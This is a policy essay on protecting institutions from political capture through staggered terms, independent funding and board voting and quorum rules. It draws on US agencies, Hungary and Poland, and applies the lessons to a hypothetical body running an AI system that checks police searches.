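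How soon a president can fill seats depends a good deal on luck, which averages hide. George W. Bush placed four new governors on the Federal Reserve's board less than 19 months after taking office in January 2001. In the first 16 months of Trump's second term, only one seat came open. Two governors from his first term were still serving, which gave him three of the seven seats, and either Cook's seat or Jerome Powell's would give him a fourth. Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, but he can remain an ordinary governor until January 2028 and has said he will stay, according to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*. The 14-year term is limiting Trump's appointments mainly because particular people have declined to leave.

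A president can also gain control of a board well before appointing most of its members. Devins and Lewis studied twelve commissions, not including the Federal Reserve, under presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of the members, but only nine or ten months to get a majority from their own party. When the White House had changed parties, getting a party majority took 13 or 14 months. A new president usually inherits some members from their own party, because most of these boards reserve some seats for the minority party. If members vote with their party, replacing one or two of them is enough to give the president control.

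Members and outgoing presidents act on this. After a change of party, commissioners from the new president's party left about 11 months before their terms ended, while those from the other party left only four or five months early. Departing presidents also tended to give their own allies the seats with the most time left.

Feinstein and Zaring found that staying on a commission has become less attractive. The average service of commissioners other than chairs fell from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. They suspect that chairs now control so much of the staff and agenda that the other seats are hardly worth keeping. Devins and Lewis, writing earlier, had found commissioners staying closer to the end of their terms. Both findings can be right, since a commissioner who fills the last two years of someone else's term stays until it ends but serves only briefly.

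### Appointees who outlast their government

Long terms protect whoever holds the seats. If a government fills an institution with loyalists and then loses an election, the loyalists stay in office. Hungary and Poland have both had this problem, mainly with constitutional courts and, in Hungary, the presidency.

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years until Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated him in April 2026. The president, Tamás Sulyok, had begun a five-year term in 2024. Péter Polt, formerly Orbán's chief prosecutor, led the Constitutional Court, whose judges have 12-year terms. Magyar repeatedly called on Sulyok to resign, but he did not. Tisza had enough seats to amend the constitution, and on 13 July parliament did so by 139 votes to 6 while Orbán's party, Fidesz, boycotted the vote. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports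 that the amendment created a procedure for removing a president who refused to sign a constitutional amendment. It also made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, an age Polt had already passed. Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July, ending his own term on the ground of a "serious loss of confidence", according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026).

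Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called the removal of the two men "perilous but necessary". The method is perilous because it requires no proof of misconduct, so the next two-thirds majority can use it on honest officials. Orbán's majority had already done something similar at the end of 2011, when it cut short the six-year term of the data protection commissioner, András Jóri, by abolishing his office and creating a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this violated the independence EU law guarantees to such regulators, but by then Jóri had been out of office for more than two years.

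Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces the dispute to late 2015, when Poland's outgoing parliament rushed to fill five seats on the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal. The incoming Law and Justice party refused to recognise the five judges and elected five of its own. The tribunal held that three of the earlier choices were valid, but the party ignored the ruling. By the end of 2016 one of the party's nominees was running the tribunal.

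Donald Tusk's coalition took power after the 2023 election without the votes to amend the constitution, and allies of Law and Justice kept the presidency. The government refused to publish the rulings of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, citing European judgments that the tribunal was no longer a lawfully established court. As the judges' nine-year terms ran out, parliament elected eight new judges between March and September 2026, which should have been a majority. President Karol Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, so the government held a ceremony in parliament instead. Nawrocki and the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, called this illegal because, in their view, the constitution requires judges to take the oath before the president. In September prosecutors charged tribunal officials with keeping new judges out, as Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials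 charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026) reports.

At the end of October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed seniority, suspended Święczkowski for a month and took temporary control. The central bank then froze the tribunal's accounts (Notes from Poland, *Poland's central bank freezes constitutional court's accounts amid leadership dispute*, 2026). On 19 November the press published a letter to the bank's governor, Adam Glapiński, in which Święczkowski claimed to be the lawful president and demanded access to the money (Rzeczpospolita, *Święczkowski napisał list. Chce od Glapińskiego dostępu do kont TK*, 2026). Glapiński also first took office under Law and Justice, and parliament plans to bring charges against him too. An expert interviewed in Money.pl's *Ryzyko destabilizacji* (2026) took the allegations seriously but doubted that they justified more turbulence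 around the central bank.

Hungary's new government cut the terms short within about three months of the election because it had the power to rewrite the constitution. The Polish terms expired on schedule, but officials from the earlier period could still obstruct the successors. Neither outcome is a good model. It would be safer to let an outside court decide whether a particular appointment broke the law and, if it did, void only that appointment. In Poland, this would have affected the three disputed seats and left the other terms to expire.

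### Carry-over to an operating body

Staggered terms are suited to institutions where an outsider needs a majority to do serious damage and a later majority can repair it. A central bank setting interest rates roughly fits this description, but a body operating a protective AI system fits it only in part. Staggered terms would slow a takeover of that body's board but do little to protect each update to the system.

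Suppose the body updates the police search system every four weeks. In the 3.9 years that a government might wait for a majority, the system would go through about 50 updates. A minister could add the "national security" exemption to any of them by frightening the existing members or bribing an engineer. Once the government had its majority, a single update might be enough to let the police collect the phone records of every journalist in the country within days, and no later board could make the police forget what they had learned. Each update therefore needs its own protection, such as a waiting period, outside tests or a high vote threshold.

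The board might also turn over faster than the Federal Reserve's. Feinstein and Zaring explain the short careers at the SEC by the high pay that securities lawyers can earn elsewhere, and AI engineers have at least as much reason to leave. If members left after three years on average, a government could appoint a majority of a seven-seat board in only 1.7 years, however long the statutory term. If members completed eight-year terms, it would take 4.6 years, which is longer than most governments have between elections. Feinstein and Zaring suggest deferring part of the pay to reward long service. The Federal Reserve Act gives governors a weaker incentive to stay by barring them from working for banks in its system for two years after they leave, unless they have served a full term.

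A statute could also limit the damage from early departures. For example, it could allow a government to fill no more than two of the seven seats between elections, whatever the reason for the vacancies, and have a panel of judges fill any further vacancies. The government would then gain very little by driving members out.

Terms should not be renewable, even for someone who has only finished a predecessor's term. But members who cannot be reappointed will think about their next job, and a minister can offer them an ambassadorship as easily as a developer can offer them a paid position. A temporary ban on later employment should therefore cover government posts as well as jobs with the system's suppliers, and the body should pay former members during the ban.

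Poland's experience suggests that new members should also take office automatically on a fixed date, so that no president or outgoing chair can block them by refusing to swear them in or locking them out. If nobody has chosen a successor by then, the old member could stay for up to six months, after which the judges would fill the seat.

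## Independent funding

A government that cannot dismiss a body's leaders can still cut its budget. Suppose the board that runs the police search system refuses the "national security" exemption, and the minister halves the board's budget for the following year. The members keep their seats, but the board has to let engineers go, stops testing the system with unlawful requests, and approves the next update without examining it closely.

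Independent funding gives a body an income that doesn't depend on a yearly decision by the people it constrains. However, every source of income still leaves someone able to threaten the body.

| Source of money | Who can use it as a threat | How |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, and ministers who draft the budget | Cut it, attach conditions, or let it lapse |
| A central bank's own earnings | The legislature | Rewrite the statute or take the surplus |
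| Fees on the regulated industry | The firms that pay | Move to another supervisor, or bargain over the service |
| Levy set by statute | The legislature, and payers who lobby or sue | Lower the rate or narrow what it applies to |
| Endowment | The donor | Refuse to add money when it runs low |

Annual appropriations give politicians the most direct control. In December 2015, Congress used the SEC's yearly budget to bar it from finishing a rule on disclosing companies' political spending. If Congress passes no budget, many agencies have to send most of their staff home, as happened for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. If a system that checks every police search closed for that long, the searches would have to stop or go ahead unchecked.

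The Federal Reserve avoids this by earning its own income. It collects interest on the bonds it holds and fees from banks, pays its expenses, and sends most of the rest to the Treasury. When its expenses exceed its income, it stops those payments and records the shortfall as a "deferred asset", which it pays down with later income, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains in *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A loss doesn't stop it from paying its bills, because a central bank can create money. Congress can still take its savings. In 2015, Congress capped the Federal Reserve's surplus at $10 billion and spent the excess, about $19 billion, on roads.

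### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. Congress funded the bureau from the Federal Reserve's income to keep it out of the yearly budget. Each quarter the Federal Reserve must transfer from its "combined earnings" the amount the bureau's director determines to be "reasonably necessary". Congress capped the yearly total at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. A director who needs more can ask Congress for it.

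A trade group for payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law", and in 2022 a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two in May 2024, in CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source for stated purposes, and that it need not fix an exact sum or expire each year. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the bureau could now finance its own agenda without any control by Congress.

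Congress still had considerable control over this funding. In July 2025 it lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent, which would have reduced that year's ceiling from about $823 million to about $446 million. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this did not qualify for the special budget procedure they were using, which requires a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The lower cap did qualify, so a simple majority was enough to cut the ceiling on funding that Congress had meant to be permanent.

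The bureau's own director then became the bigger threat. Since the Seila Law ruling of 2020, the president has been able to dismiss the director at will, and in February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the acting director. The next day Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0, saying the bureau could run on its reserves for a quarter. In October he told an interviewer that he was working to "close down the agency". By November the bureau had spent its reserves, and Vought said he could not lawfully request more because the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" to pay from. He asked Congress for the money instead.

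Vought relied on a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law. The office read "earnings" as profits, meaning revenue minus interest expenses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Federal Reserve's expenses began to exceed its income in late 2022. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation, so it had to pay banks more on the balances they kept with it. Under the memo's reading, a central bank that raised interest rates could accidentally cut off a consumer agency's income.

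The statute's text gives the argument some support, since dictionaries define earnings as what remains after costs and Congress wrote "revenues" elsewhere in the statute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) adds that paying the bureau in loss-making years raises a separate constitutional problem under the Appropriations Clause.

Judge Edward Davila, who wrote the California order, found that the same dictionaries also define earnings as anything earned, such as wages. He thought the business meaning didn't suit a central bank, which doesn't aim at profit and keeps operating through losses. The memo also subtracted only interest, whereas any ordinary measure of profit subtracts all expenses. The bureau had also told another court in 2024 that the phrase referred to income. Davila held in any case that the director of one agency has no authority to calculate the earnings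 of another.

His reading is stronger, and the government's own figures help show why. By mid-January 2026 the Federal Reserve's deferred asset had shrunk from $243.818 billion to $243.700 billion, and the government told Davila that the "profits" were back. On the government's reading, a fall of about 0.05 per cent had restored the bureau's source of funding. Congress can hardly have wanted the bureau's existence to depend on so small a change.

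Court orders have kept the bureau funded. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson, in Washington, ruled that an earlier injunction already required Vought to request funds. She wrote that the government had "manufactured" the lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*. Vought then requested $145 million for January to March 2026. Judge Davila's order of 13 March had no end date. The bureau appealed that order on 11 May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB surprisingly appeals Judge Davila's funding decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeal surprised lawyers who thought the bureau had given up the argument.

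A third judge, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled for a coalition of states on 25 September 2026. She declared that "combined earnings" means gross revenue and that Vought's refusal had violated the separation of powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. Her ruling requires Mark Paoletta, Vought's successor as acting director, to request the necessary funds, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). The Oregon case was still open in November.

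Both sides have also gone to Congress. In June all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the funding and lock it in, as Berry (2026) reports in *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*. In July Vought urged a House panel to restrict the bureau's money and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

The funding rule protected the bureau from a hostile Congress but let the director decide how much to request. Once the president could dismiss the director, he gained control over the funding too. The three rulings have only partly fixed this, because the director still determines what is "reasonably necessary", and a future director could request very little. Others also had to be able to sue, because the bureau's head would not challenge his own decision. The challenges came from a staff union, several non-profit groups and the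 states.

### Fees from the industry

Funding a regulator through fees frees it from the government budget but makes it reliant on the firms it regulates. The danger depends largely on whether those firms can leave its supervision.

Before 2008, American banks could choose their main federal supervisor by choosing what kind of charter to hold. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees from the institutions that chose it. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the OTS from the supervisor of national banks. Binyamin Appelbaum and Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* in 2008 that Countrywide executives said the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator.

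Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the OTS's revenue between 2003 and 2008. In 2008 the agency that insures deposits pressed the OTS to lower the bank's safety rating. The OTS resisted until a week before the bank collapsed that September, in the largest bank failure in US history. The law that created the CFPB also abolished the OTS and barred most banks under serious enforcement orders from switching supervisors.

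These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before it switched, and banks under other supervisors failed as well. Broader studies have mixed results. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that banks tended to receive better ratings after changing supervisors, and then failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. But Richard Rosen, who studied earlier switches, found that banks often earned higher returns afterwards without taking more risk. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal examiners who took turns inspecting the same banks, and found that the federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Agarwal's team attributed the gap mainly to the states' concern for local economies, and found no support for the idea that the examiners were serving their own interests.

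A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States cannot choose its regulator. Under a 1992 law, it pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when it applies for approval, which was about $4.3 million for a full application in 2025. Such fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. In return, the agency accepts review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the programme.

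The fees made reviews much faster. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after.

Critics have focused on the deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. Also in 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of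 life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that were later withdrawn.

On this evidence, the fees have probably done more good than harm, and the harm, if it is real, comes from the deadlines. But the industry got a say in the deadlines because it paid the fees. An operating body that charged an AI developer for each update it reviewed would face the same bargaining. The developer would want an answer within, say, ten days. If nobody fully understood the update by then, the reviewer would have to either approve it anyway or miss a target on which the body's income depended.

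### An endowment from the company under review

A large enough endowment can remove the need to negotiate funding each year. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, has a trust that resembles an endowment. Meta put $130 million into it in 2019, expecting the money to last about six years, and added $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money, and because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot take it back.

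The trust is too small to fund the board permanently. The first plan implied spending about $22 million a year, which would require about $540 million in capital at a 4 per cent return. Meta had contributed $280 million by 2022, which would yield about $11 million a year at the same rate. The trustees therefore have to spend the capital, and Meta can decide whether to replace it.

Because a trust funds the Oversight Board, Meta can't punish it for a single unwelcome ruling, as it could if it set the board's budget each year. The board has overruled Meta in most of the cases it has decided, but those cases mostly concern single posts and cost Meta little. The members' willingness to overrule Meta would matter more in an expensive dispute when the trust was running low.

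### Carry-over to an operating body

A funding guarantee is enough only if the body can buy what it needs. A central bank can buy almost everything it needs, which is mainly economists, offices and ordinary computers. A body that operates a protective AI system also needs specialised chips, somewhere to run them, and engineers who understand the model. Few firms supply these, and the body may have to resist pressure from some of those firms.

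The most useful funding proposal is in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which describes an industry-funded regulator for AI developers under a government supervisor. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold much of the budget. The statute would set a minimum and maximum levy as percentages of spending on computing.

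He uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. An operating body with 60 such engineers would need $60 million a year for their pay alone. If the levy applied to $200 billion of annual spending, a rate of 0.03 per cent would cover that.

The CFPB's history suggests some changes to this plan. Thomas would have the supervisor approve the budget, but he accepts that the president now controls any supervising agency, so a hostile president could hold the budget at the minimum. An operating body should instead receive a fixed amount without anyone's request or approval, and auditors could check the spending afterwards. The meaning of "spending on computing" could also be disputed, as the meaning of "combined earnings" was. A company that runs its own models on its own chips might argue that it spends nothing. The statute should define the term by example and set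 a sum in dollars that the body keeps receiving while the courts settle any dispute. It should also let outsiders, including the courts that receive the system's reports and the people whose records it protects, sue if the money stops.

None of this would help if the host switched off the servers. Thomas recounts that when the AI company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The government has since lifted the controls after informal negotiations. A protective AI system built on such a model would have stopped working even though nobody had interfered with the operating body's board or budget. Courts are exposed to similar disruptions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed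 sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole.

A guarantee of computing power should specify the work to be done, such as answering every search request within a minute and running a full set of tests before each update, rather than a sum of money, because a sum that buys enough computing this year may not do so in three years. A contract with one cloud company is a weak guarantee, since the company might prefer paying damages to angering its government. Two hosts with different owners would be safer, provided that each had an up-to-date copy of the system and could run the whole workload alone. Extra copies would also give thieves more chances to steal the weights, so the hosts should store the weights encrypted, with the operating body controlling the keys.

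For a narrow task, the body could own the machines that run its system. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and a system that checks a few thousand warrants a day might need only a handful of servers, at several hundred thousand dollars each. The body would still depend on chip makers for spare parts and replacements, but a refusal to sell would take years to do its full damage, whereas a host can cut off access in minutes. The body would also still need a developer, since training a leading model would cost far more than its budget. The original contract should therefore give it a permanent right to run and modify the weights, whatever happens to the developer.

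The statute also has to set rules for police searches during an outage. If police may search freely whenever the system is down, the government gains by underfunding it. If a judge must approve every search by telephone, outages slow police work, which gives ministers a reason to keep the system running.

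## Multimember boards, quorums and voting rules

Secure tenure and a guaranteed budget are of little use if the official they protect will do what a minister wants. If one director runs the police search system, a minister who bribes, frightens or persuades her can get a "national security" exemption added in the next update. With a board, he has to win over several people, and any member who refuses can publish a dissent, so courts and journalists know where to look. If different authorities choose the members, no single authority can fill the board with allies.

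### Members chosen by different routes

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has twelve voting members. Seven are the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms. The other five are presidents of regional reserve banks. The president of the New York bank always votes, and the presidents of the other eleven banks take turns in the remaining four seats. Each bank's directors, except those who represent commercial banks, choose its president for a five-year term.

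Four governors loyal to the president would be a majority of the Federal Reserve's seven-member board but only a third of the twelve-member Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. In September 2025 Stephen Miran joined the board while on leave from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, and immediately voted to cut rates by half a point. The other eleven committee members voted for a quarter-point cut, and the committee's public statement recorded his dissent.

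The two routes are not fully separate, because the governors must approve each reserve bank president and can dismiss one. The terms of all twelve bank presidents also end together, most recently in February 2026. When those terms end, four loyal governors could refuse to approve another term for any bank president who had voted against a rate cut.

Leadership posts on a board also carry power beyond a vote. In January 2025 Michael Barr resigned as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, its lead on bank regulation, to avoid a long legal fight over whether Trump could take the post from him. He remained a governor. *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (Tarullo 2025) points out that the Federal Reserve Act protects governors from dismissal but doesn't specify whether this covers their leadership posts. A president can therefore try to change who directs a board's work without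 removing anyone from the board.

### How many votes to require

Suppose a board has seven members, and an outsider can turn each of them with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A single director would give in with probability 20 per cent. The probability of turning at least m of the seven is

P(m) = Σ C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = 7,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of seven. For m = 4 the terms are 2.87, 0.43, 0.04 and 0.001 per cent, which add up to 3.3 per cent.

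The outsider may instead want to block an action, such as repairing a flaw that lets some searches through. If an action needs v votes on a seven-member board, any 8 − v members can block it.

| Votes needed to act | Chance the outsider can force an action | Members needed to block | Chance the outsider can block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.3% | 6 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 4 | 3.3% |
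| 5 | 0.5% | 3 | 14.8% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 2 | 42.3% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 1 | 79.0% |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five lowers the risk of a forced action by 2.9 percentage points but raises the risk of a blocked one by 11.5 points, exactly four times as much. If outsiders are equally likely to attempt either, five votes are better than four only when a forced action would do more than four times the harm of a blocked one. Six votes are better than five only when a forced action would do more than 64 times the harm. Very high thresholds therefore make sense only for actions that could be disastrous and that the board can safely postpone.

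The threshold also has to be based on the total number of seats rather than on attendance. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026), a survey of the rules at 76 US commissions, describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on two votes out of five. Three commissioners make a quorum, the minimum needed for a board to act, and a majority of those present decides. On a seven-member board with a quorum of four, the same rule would let three members act at a poorly attended meeting. An outsider who could choose the meeting would then have a 14.8 per cent chance of success instead of 3.3 per cent.

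All these figures hold only if members give in independently of one another, but an emergency puts pressure on everyone at once. Suppose one year in five brings an emergency in which each member gives in with probability 0.6, and the probability is 0.1 in other years. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that an outsider can get five members to give in rises from 0.5 to 8.4 per cent. Nearly all of that risk falls in the emergency years.

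A voting rule gives no protection against someone who can replace every member. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a president will dismiss the whole board and appoint loyalists. The total risk of a forced action is then 13.0 per cent under a four-vote rule, 10.4 per cent under a five-vote rule and 10.0 per cent under a unanimity rule. Since Slaughter, most US boards have been in roughly this position, although the Senate can delay the new appointments.

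### Party balance and deadlock

Many US boards limit how many members may come from one party. Bednar and Phillips cite a 2018 study by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, which found that these limits change the ideological make-up of commissions, even though a president could in theory fill the other party's seats with people who secretly agree with him. One likely reason is that senators from the other party often hold up the president's nominees until he also nominates someone loyal to their side. Presidents may compensate in the seats reserved for their own party. George Krause and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in 2019 that presidents put more weight on loyalty, and less on competence, when filling those seats than when choosing the head of a single-director agency.

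These rules limit how many members can come from one party but set no minimum for the other, so a board with empty seats can comply even if all its members belong to one party. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* reports that Trump dismissed 16 Democrats from 11 party-balanced bodies whose members had no for-cause protection. Nearly 40 per cent of such bodies were left with no Democrats.

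The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to make policy or enforce the law, so neither party can act alone, but either can block the other. The news site IVN (2026) reports that party-line deadlocks had become more common before the commission lost its quorum in 2025.

Former commissioners disagree about what causes the stalemates. In The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, the Republican Caroline Hunter attributes them to the bipartisan structure. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, and Trevor Potter, a Republican, blame some Republican members' lack of interest in enforcing the law against anyone. Both explanations can be true, because the structure gives each side a veto and the members choose how often to use it. But a tie at the FEC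 leaves the accused unpunished, so the four-vote rule favours whoever wants less enforcement.

### Boards without a quorum

Bednar and Phillips list 15 commissions that lacked a quorum at some point between January and early October 2025. Dismissals were the immediate cause at eight. Resignations, expired terms and a failure to appoint anyone explain the rest. Three of the 15 had lacked a quorum since before Trump returned to office. The table gives four of the most important cases.

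| Board | Quorum lost in 2025 | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 27 January | Approving major discrimination lawsuits; changing rules and guidance |
| National Labor Relations Board | 27 January, and again on 28 March after a court had reinstated a dismissed member | The board's decisions in disputes between employers and workers |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 28 March | Decisions on appeals by dismissed federal employees |
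| Federal Election Commission | 30 April | Investigations, fines, new rules, formal legal advice and public meetings |

The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum as the government was dismissing thousands of federal employees. One of its three members had retired, and Trump dismissed another. Employees could not go straight to court, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2021 that they must first go through the board, even when it could not act. That court called the missing quorum a "temporary circumstance", but the gap lasted from 2017 to 2022 and left a backlog of 3,800 cases. In 2025 a different appeals court doubted that the system still worked as Congress intended. By the end of that year, the Senate had confirmed new members for the two employment boards and the labour board, giving the president's party a majority on each.

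The FEC's gap has lasted longer. Trump dismissed Weintraub and two Republicans resigned, which left three members, and a third Republican left in October 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that Trump named no replacements for more than nine months after the quorum lapsed. The remaining two members could not fine anyone during most of the 2026 midterm campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, so delay can permanently rule out those penalties.

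The Senate planned to vote on two Republican nominees on 7 December 2026. Confirming both would bring the FEC to exactly four members, so every decision would have to be unanimous. If an outsider had a 20 per cent chance of winning over each member, the chance of blocking any given action would be 59 per cent. One more dismissal would end the quorum again.

Other boards kept working because their quorum rules were looser. Bednar and Phillips distinguish a fixed quorum, based on all the seats the law creates, from one based only on the members in office. Congress usually chose a fixed quorum when it wrote the rule, but agencies that wrote their own more often counted only the members in office, which let them continue through vacancies. When Trump dismissed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration, a banking regulator, the agency declared the remaining member a quorum.

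The choice of quorum determines what a government gains by dismissing members. If the quorum is fixed, the government can stop the board from acting, but it needs new appointees before it can use the board's powers. If the quorum shrinks with the membership, the government can dismiss everyone except an ally and let that person run the agency alone. A single-director agency is even easier to take over, because a president can often install an acting director without the Senate's consent, under a law that does not cover most members of commissions.

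The Consumer Product Safety Commission has five seats and normally needs three members for a quorum. As a compromise, Congress lets two members act for six months if only two remain. That period began when Trump dismissed three members in May 2025. The exception gives the Senate time to fill seats, but it also lets a government leave the full commission's powers with two members for six months.

Staff can also keep some work going when a board lacks a quorum. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that two members could not exercise the powers of the labour board, which needs three for a quorum. The board then delegated many tasks to its staff in case it lost its quorum. When that happened in 2025, staff used those delegations to continue much of its work, including processing complaints, according to the law firm Tully Rinckey.

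### What Congress can still require

Slaughter left Congress free to decide how many members must take part in a decision and how many must agree. According to the Congressional Research Service, either rule might limit presidential control. If an agency needs a quorum, the Senate could keep it from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. If a party-balanced agency needs a supermajority, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. The Service warns that either rule could also slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all.

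Both rules are weaker than they seem if the president can dismiss the members. Consider a five-seat commission that needs four votes to act and has three members from the president's party and two from the other. If the president dismisses the two, the remaining three cannot act. The four-vote rule has kept one party from using the agency's powers, but the president can still shut the agency down. That may be acceptable for an agency that mainly issues new rules, since the old ones stay in force, but it is much worse for a body that hears appeals.

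An exception for vacancies would remove even the first benefit. The Federal Reserve's board needs five votes for certain decisions, such as emergency lending to firms other than banks. If fewer than five governors are in office, a unanimous vote of those who remain is enough. This exception is fairly safe at the Federal Reserve because the president can remove governors only for cause. If the president could dismiss an agency's members at will, he could lower the threshold by dismissing some of them.

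Bednar and Phillips propose that Congress address one-party boards by denying a board a quorum unless its current members include people from at least two parties. They also argue that courts should block any dismissal that would destroy a quorum until the Senate has confirmed a replacement. They reason that the president has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and a commission without a quorum cannot execute them. They made this argument before Slaughter, and the Court's broad view of the removal power in that case makes it harder to win. Their proposal to let people take their cases straight to court when a board has no quorum is more practical because it doesn't restrict the president.

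### Carry-over to an operating body

Voting rules protect a board when outsiders have to win over its members separately, and when doing nothing is tolerable if the members disagree. An operating body would meet the first condition only if several authorities chose its members and none of them could dismiss the others' choices. Suppose the government appoints two of seven members, both of whom obey it, and an update needs five votes. The government then has to win over at least three of the other five. If each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in, the government has a 5.8 per cent chance of succeeding. If it appoints three members, it needs at least two of the other four, and its chance rises to 18.1 per cent. A statute should therefore limit each appointer to two seats. The senior courts, the opposition in the legislature and the legal profession could fill the others.

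How much harm a deadlock does depends on what the board is voting on. A deadlock at the FEC leaves a violation unpunished, but if the board of an operating body deadlocks over an update, the existing police system goes on refusing warrantless searches. A high threshold for updates therefore does less harm than a high threshold at the FEC. But a deadlock over a malfunction could let unlawful searches continue for weeks, so stopping the system should require fewer votes than changing it.

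| Action | Votes out of seven | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Give a copy of the weights to anyone new | 6 | None of the votes may come from a deputy |
| Change the weights or instructions, or add a tool or permission | 5 | Outside tests and a waiting period come first |
| Pause the system | 3 | The pause ends after three days unless four members extend it |
| Fix a security flaw | 2 | The fix may not add any permission, and ends after 14 days unless five members approve it |

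Releasing the weights should require the most votes because nobody can recall a copy, while a delay usually does little harm. If a pause requires three votes, an outsider has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being able to prevent a necessary pause, but a 14.8 per cent chance of being able to force an unnecessary one. This rule is acceptable only if judges check search requests during the pause, as they should in any outage. Otherwise a pause should require as many votes as an update.

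The two-vote rule for security fixes is the riskiest, since an outsider would have a 42.3 per cent chance of turning two members and could then describe the "national security" exemption as a repair. Before anyone installs a fix, an outside tester should therefore confirm that the repaired system still refuses a standard set of unlawful requests. The servers could also use cryptography to reject any change that lacks the required members' signatures.

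Each threshold should be based on all seven seats, so that nobody can lower it by creating vacancies. But after three vacancies the body could no longer approve an ordinary update, so the statute has to specify what happens to the system then.

One option is to shut the system down when the board loses its quorum. This would prevent the system from running when nobody had full authority to correct it. It would also let a government that wanted to be rid of the system do so easily, by driving out three members. The people whose records the system protects would then lose that protection, like the federal employees whose appeals board had stopped working.

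The alternative is to keep the last approved version running. Campaign finance law works somewhat like this when the FEC has no quorum. The law stays in force and staff still publish candidates' financial reports, although civil enforcement has to wait (Garrett 2025). An AI system could do better because it would continue to refuse unlawful requests without a vote on each one, so a government that drove out three members would gain nothing immediately.

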